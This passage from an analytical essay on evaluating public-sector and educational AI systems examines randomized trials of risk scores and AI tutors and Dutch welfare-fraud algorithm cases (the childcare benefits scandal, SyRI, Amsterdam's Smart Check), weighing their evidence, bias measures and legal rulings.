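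Families in Colorado could make similar complaints. The county and the tool's designers agreed not to disclose which features the final model uses, though they published the longer list of candidate features. The workers got no explanation of why a score was high or low. Families that the agency decides not to investigate often never learn that anyone reported them, so they cannot correct mistakes in their records or consent to the trial.

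The county could reply that its workers already had access to nearly all the information behind the score and were making these decisions long before the tool existed. This weakens the privacy objection, because the tool gives officials little new knowledge about a family, but it doesn't justify keeping the model's features secret. Under the proportionality test, the trial would help the county show that the tool is suitable for protecting children. The county would still have to show why it could not protect them equally well with a model it was willing to publish.

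Some reviews examine an AI tool's social effects without comparing its results with those of other methods. Allegheny County's (2020) draft ethics report on its risk score, for example, deliberately leaves out whether other methods protect children better. An official could not tell from that report alone whether the score was worth having, and would learn little from the Colorado results alone about how a family might appeal.

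### AI tutors with opposite results

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half the classes used Google's Gemini in about half their maths lessons for eight weeks, with two pupils sharing each device. Teachers in both groups had the same training, and an outside organisation ran the tests. The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations, which would move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 0.03 and 0.49.

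Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. On the trial's estimates, a pupil who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, and one who started one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. Keeping Gemini from the best pupils would narrow the gap only by reducing their gains, so a school would do better to look for ways to help the weakest pupils more. Google and Fab AI suspect that weak reading and little experience with computers hold some pupils back.

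*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Some year groups spent their remedial maths sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo available in a chat window. The others had their usual remedial lessons, which often included other maths software. Khan Academy raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as earlier studies had found without the AI tutor. The typical pupil wrote to Khanmigo on only a third of practice days, and mostly sent bare answers or clicked on suggested questions. The trial is therefore better evidence about the effects of regular practice than about those of AI.

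A vendor can choose which result to emphasise. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan prefers 0.14, the estimated gain for a pupil who took an active part for a full year. He founded Khan Academy, though it had no part in running the trial. The higher figure suggests what the programme might achieve if pupils used it as intended. A school deciding whether to buy the programme should give more weight to the lower figure, because its pupils will also use the programme unevenly.

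The University of Maryland's provost wanted a trial before giving an AI assistant to all 40,000 students. In that trial, reported in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose half of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online coursework by 0.90. The losses were more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents did not go to university, as for others.

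Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts these effects because only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant. Across all courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 standard deviations. If the assistant had harmed only the students who used it, they would have had to lose nearly two standard deviations on average, which is hard to believe. Perhaps the instructors changed how they taught once they had an assistant. With only 30 instructors, the lottery may also have given the two groups different kinds of teachers. The result was a good reason to delay the launch and test again, but it is weak evidence that the assistant itself damages learning.

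A larger trial, with 7,200 students, found the reverse. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let instructors design AI tools for their own classes, from exam coaches to simulated business negotiations. Students' scores on exams without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations. The researchers credit the instructors' freedom to design their own tools, which is plausible, but no group received a standard tool for comparison.

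The same trial shows the risk of relying on what users say. In a survey of students who had the tools, sixteen times as many said AI had improved the course as said it had worsened it. Yet in ordinary course evaluations, these students were no more satisfied than students without the tools.

### A checklist that every tutor could pass

Suppose a school assesses AI tutors with a checklist based on principles. The checklist covers whether students know they are talking to a machine, whether the school protects their data, whether a teacher remains in charge, and whether the whole class has access. The tutors in Sierra Leone, Tennessee and Maryland could all pass. In Sierra Leone, for instance, parents gave their consent, teachers led the lessons, and the researchers removed personal details from the chats before analysing them. In Maryland, instructors chose the course materials the assistant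 could use. Neither school could have predicted from the answers whether results would get better or worse.

Most instructors in Maryland left the assistant in its default mode, which answers questions directly, instead of switching to the mode that guides students towards an answer. A better checklist might have caught this problem. Oreopoulos and Low cite an earlier experiment in which unrestricted access to a chatbot hurt high school students' later exam results, while a version that only gave guidance avoided the harm. A school could therefore add "guides students instead of answering for them" to its checklist, and apply this rule, learned from a trial, to new tutors without running a trial each time.

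The checklist also covers things that test scores don't measure, such as consent and privacy. If the researchers in Sierra Leone had skipped parental consent and read the chats with the pupils' names attached, the maths results would probably have been the same.

### Chatbots and loneliness

AI's effect on well-being is harder to test than its effect on maths, partly because so many people already use chatbots. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI reported a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voice styles, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, to depend on it more and to spend less time with other people.

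That finding does not show that chatbots make people lonely. The researchers randomised the kind of conversation but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so there was no comparison group that spent the four weeks without one. The trial gives better evidence about chatbot design. Voice seemed to help with loneliness at first compared with text, but the advantage faded among heavy users.

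### What a trial can miss

Trials often miss rare harms. In the Colorado trial, the teams could see the scores of about 2,340 children. If none of those children had suffered a particular harm, the researchers could be 95% confident only that its true rate was below about 3 in 2,340, or 1 in 780. American agencies receive about four million reports of maltreatment a year, so at that rate the harm would result from more than 5,000 of them.

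Slow harms may appear after the comparison has ended. The hospital records in Colorado stopped three months after the last families entered the trial, and by then workers could see scores for every new report. New workers who have always had a score may never learn to judge a difficult case without one, and there would be no comparison group left to show this. A trial can also miss effects that reach both groups. Parents who hear that the county scores families may become afraid to ask for help, whichever group the lottery put them in, so comparing the groups would not reveal their fear.

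Researchers can sometimes measure a possible wrong as an outcome. Grimon and Mills, for example, counted investigations of low-risk Black children as well as hospital visits. But someone has to suspect the wrong before anyone can count it, and the count doesn't determine how large a reduction in injuries would justify the wrong, if any reduction could.

Choosing which outcomes to measure also depends on values. The harm index gives no weight to a parent's distress when an investigator arrives, and the tutor trials mostly measured marks, though a school may also want pupils to enjoy maths or learn to work alone. In Northampton County, the extra foster placements may seem good to people who think agencies leave too many children in danger and harmful to those who think agencies break up too many families. Following the children for longer could show how they fared, but the two sides might still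 disagree about how to weigh a child's safety against her life with her parents.

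## Case reports of public-sector systems

Researchers who run a trial measure only the outcomes they thought of. Journalists, judges and parliamentary inquiries usually start from a complaint and work back to the system behind it, so they can find harms and wrongs that nobody planned to measure. Three well-documented cases from the Netherlands concern systems for detecting fraud or mistakes in benefit claims.

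### The childcare benefits scandal

Over six years the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most of them were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

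Parents also described marriages that broke up under the strain. Statistics Netherlands counted more than a thousand children of affected parents whom the authorities had placed outside the home, some of them in foster care. But when it compared these families with similar ones in 2022, it found no sign that the scandal had made child protection measures more likely on average, though it may have done so in particular families.

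The tax authority used a risk model to choose which claims its staff should check. The model was trained on earlier claims that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and it treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Staff who received a high-scoring claim did not learn the reason for its score. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the algorithm played "a leading role" in the scandal. Yet officials also picked out families without it. In 2014 they stopped payments to more than 200 families because they suspected the childminding agency those families used.

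Much of the harm came from the law, which officials read to mean that a parent who couldn't prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs had no right to any benefit for that year. If she had received €12,000 and couldn't account for €200 of her own contribution, she had to repay the whole €12,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this reading until October 2019. The tax authority also refused instalment plans to many parents because it classed their mistakes as deliberate or grossly negligent. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that officials, ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed these parents.

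So the model influenced who came under suspicion, while the law and its enforcement determined how much those people lost. Suppose officials check 1 in 100 Dutch parents and 3 in 100 foreign parents, and half of those they check cannot account for €200. If each of these parents must repay €12,000, the average loss is €60 per Dutch parent and €180 per foreign parent. If they repay only the €200, the averages are €1 and €3. A fairer model would close the gap between the groups, but a missing receipt could still ruin a family unless the law were milder.

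An assessor who tested only the model's accuracy would have missed the harm to the families. Under the strict reading of the law, a claim with a missing receipt was incorrect, so a model that flagged it had made a correct prediction. To see the harm, the assessor would have had to examine what happened to the families.

Ossewaarde (2026) concludes in *How Government and AI Cannot Be Allied* that public administrations should put democratic values and the accountability of officials ahead of efficiency. Accountability alone would not have been enough, because parents could take the tax authority to court and for years judges sided with the authority. The effects on families best explain why the scandal was so grave, but they don't explain everything that was wrong with the risk scores. A foreign parent whom officials checked and quickly cleared lost very little, but she could still object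 that the state had suspected her because of her nationality.

### The court ruling on SyRI

Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) was a legal instrument that let Dutch public bodies combine their files to look for benefit and tax fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how it worked. Cities, the tax authority and other bodies sent their data to a central bureau, which replaced names with codes and compared the data with a risk model. The bureau then restored the identities of people flagged as suspicious and passed their details to the ministry of social affairs. Analysts there decided which people to report as worth investigating.

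The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, including work, housing and debts. Parliament had passed the law without debate, although the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills, had warned that it hardly limited what the government could collect. In an earlier Dutch project, in 2005, officials used water consumption in 65 municipalities to check how benefit recipients were living, just as the imaginary city uses its water records. The Correspondent's *An algorithm was taken to court and it lost* reports that SyRI picked out 1,263 suspicious addresses in Rotterdam.

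Several civil society groups, a trade union and two well-known writers sued the state. The court declined to hear the writers' claims on procedural grounds, leaving only the organisations as claimants. They challenged the legislation itself, so they didn't have to show that any particular person had lost a benefit because of SyRI.

The Hague District Court (2020) tested the SyRI legislation against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, using a form of the proportionality test. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing social need, citing the state's estimate of up to €1 billion a year in welfare fraud. The claimants argued that SyRI projects had produced no useful results, but the court said the state did not have to show in advance that the system was effective.

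SyRI failed in court because its legislation did not fairly balance fighting fraud with protecting private life. The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret so that people could not adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. It told the court that SyRI used a simple decision tree, but gave the judges no way to check this. The law did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or produced a report about them, and the judges found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against such a report.

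Secrecy also prevented the court from checking for discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that the system would link fraud with low social status or an immigrant background. The court ruled that without insight into the model, or other safeguards to compensate, nobody could conclude that the interference was always proportionate. It also found that the legislation did too little to limit which data the government used and for what purpose.

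The Dutch court held that a SyRI risk report significantly affected a person's private life even if no investigation followed. Officials could keep a report for up to two years, and the police could request it. The US Supreme Court took a narrower view of TransUnion's unsent alerts, but the cases differ in that several Dutch agencies could see a SyRI report, and the Dutch judges were reviewing a law rather than a claim for damages.

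People who judge AI by its effects could also distrust a secret system, since secrecy lets mistakes go uncorrected. But an assessor who waited for proof of harm before stopping SyRI might have waited forever, because the people best placed to complain often didn't know there were reports about them. The state had to justify the interference, so the lack of evidence counted against SyRI. The ruling is therefore easiest to explain by a duty that the state owes to people whose files it searches. Like Vredenburgh, the judges wanted transparency for what people could do with it. They also wanted it so that a court could check the state's reasons.

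Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the ruling is important but has limited immediate effects, because the court focused on the circumstances of SyRI and said little about automated fraud detection in general. A government could still try to build a system that was open, narrow and tested for bias, as Amsterdam was already doing.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether the application needs investigating. Investigators can ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced, and she may have to wait longer for her money. More than half of the investigations find nothing wrong.

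In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over this first decision. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) stresses the further aim of keeping vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much benefit must repay the excess. The city projected that Smart Check would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

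Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age. Data scientists trained it on 3,400 past investigations with a method that shows how each characteristic affects the score. *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethics guide. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. Amnesty International (2023) called for a ban on "black box" algorithms and for a compulsory register. Smart Check was explainable, and the city had registered it voluntarily.

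In May 2022 the city tested the model on real applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

How biased the model looked depended on the measure, as Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows with figures for the original version:

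| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants with nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly across groups. This aim is defensible, but it can leave people with sound applications facing unequal risks. Suppose 80 of every 100 Dutch applicants and 50 of every 100 foreign applicants submit sound applications. If the model wrongly flags ten of every 100 applicants in each group, it meets the city's standard, but a Dutch applicant with a sound application has a 1 in 8 chance of a needless investigation, while a foreign applicant with one has a 1 in 5 chance.

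The data scientists then changed how much each past case counted in training. Where investigators had found a problem, cases of people with Western nationalities counted for more and cases of people with non-Western nationalities for less. Where they had found no problem, the team did the reverse. The reweighting almost eliminated the gap on the city's chosen measure. But it widened the gap in the last row of the table, as expected from the mathematical results on conflicting criteria, and put full-time parents at a greater disadvantage.

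### What happened in the pilot

In 2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The groups most likely to be wrongly flagged had changed again:

| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Dutch applicants | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, in testing | Almost equal for Western and non-Western | Men |
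| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% |

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also led to more investigations than before and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved one. The training data probably contributed to this, because more than half of the past cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have reduced flags by raising the score that triggered an investigation, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

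Some of the reversal may have been chance. If 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged. A gap at least that large would appear roughly one time in six even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women.

The city gives a more favourable account on Openresearch.amsterdam. It says the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and it calls the bias analysis inconclusive. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced them, so the city had nothing to compare it with. If so, neither side can know what caseworkers would have done with those 1,600 applications. Randomly assigning applications to the model or to caseworkers would have given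 a clearer answer.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain that the model didn't discriminate. The project manager had wanted another 12 months to improve the model. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

If Lighthouse Reports is right, the model put more people through investigations for little gain, so an assessor concerned only with effects would also have stopped the pilot. But she would then have asked what would replace it. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias and has postponed it several times. The duty not to discriminate explains the alderman's decision, but it also applies to decisions people make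 without software.

No one could have predicted these results from the data protection officer's approval or the human rights assessment. The register entry still describes the model as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing cases. It records that the model is out of use but does not give the pilot's results.

### The objection to the purpose

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and interest-group representatives, had asked the city to stop the experiment long before the pilot. In March 2022, two months before the city found bias in the first model, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. It considered using everyone's personal data disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to using age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control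 over such algorithms.

The city removed age and some other characteristics from the model and carried on. This answered a complaint about one variable, but no change the data scientists made to the list of variables could settle whether the city should score applicants at all. Elected councillors should have decided that. According to the Pulitzer Center, they learned of the project only in the month the city planned to start the pilot.

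The city could reply that it already checked every application, that the council's 3% figure left out honest mistakes, which can also lead to debt, and that a good model would spare people needless home visits. These are serious points, and they show that the complaint about proportionality depends partly on effects. If Smart Check had halved the number of investigations without missing more errors, applicants would have benefited much more, but the complaint about democratic control would have been just as strong.

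Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also recommended ending the project. He thought it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown enough need for it to justify that risk. He later asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. That question belongs to effect-based assessment, because answering it means comparing Smart Check with other ways of helping the same people, which a bias test doesn't do.

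Others think the purpose itself can be acceptable. In Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), an advisory committee judged that a city may use risk profiling to select welfare recipients for re-examination under strict conditions. But better safeguards may not persuade the recipients. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased their trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it. Their opposition still matters because they know what an investigation is like and the city had said it was building the model partly for their benefit, though it doesn't prove that the system would wrong them.

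### What case reports can and cannot show

A single case can refute a general claim. Amsterdam's welfare model treated people unfairly in use even though its builders had consulted experts, completed the recommended assessments and corrected the bias they found in testing, so these steps do not guarantee fairness. Cases also show how harm comes about. An assessor who knows about the childcare scandal will ask what happens to a family after a system flags it, and one who knows about SyRI will ask whether the family can find out that it was flagged.

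These cases don't show how often public-sector systems fail, because reporters and courts chose them after somebody suspected a problem. The Pulitzer Center cites an advocacy group's count of at least 11 cases in which American states used algorithms to help distribute benefits, often with troubling results, but such a group is likely to list the troubled systems first. Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026) reports that the Dutch register contained more than 1,300 algorithms by April 2026. Dividing the known scandals by that total would not give a failure rate, because the register includes things like smart traffic lights and nobody has looked for harm from most of its entries.

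Openness affects which failures become known. The bias in Amsterdam's system is public largely because the city tested for it and let outsiders check. Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports its documents immediately, whereas the reporters had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere. Rotterdam told them it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and the French social security agency had never audited its own model for bias. Headlines about Amsterdam might lead a council that read nothing further to decide that testing its own system was too risky.

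One failed pilot cannot show that a fair welfare model is impossible. Smart Check's designers might have succeeded with better training data, or they might have failed again for reasons nobody has yet found.

Choosing systems before their outcomes are known would give better evidence about rates of harm. *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025) examines how the ten largest Dutch municipalities comply with data protection law when they use algorithms. The cities were chosen by size rather than because of a scandal, but the study covers compliance, not what happened to residents. To estimate how often such systems harm people, researchers would have to take every benefits algorithm that cities registered in a given year and follow the claimants, including those who never complained.
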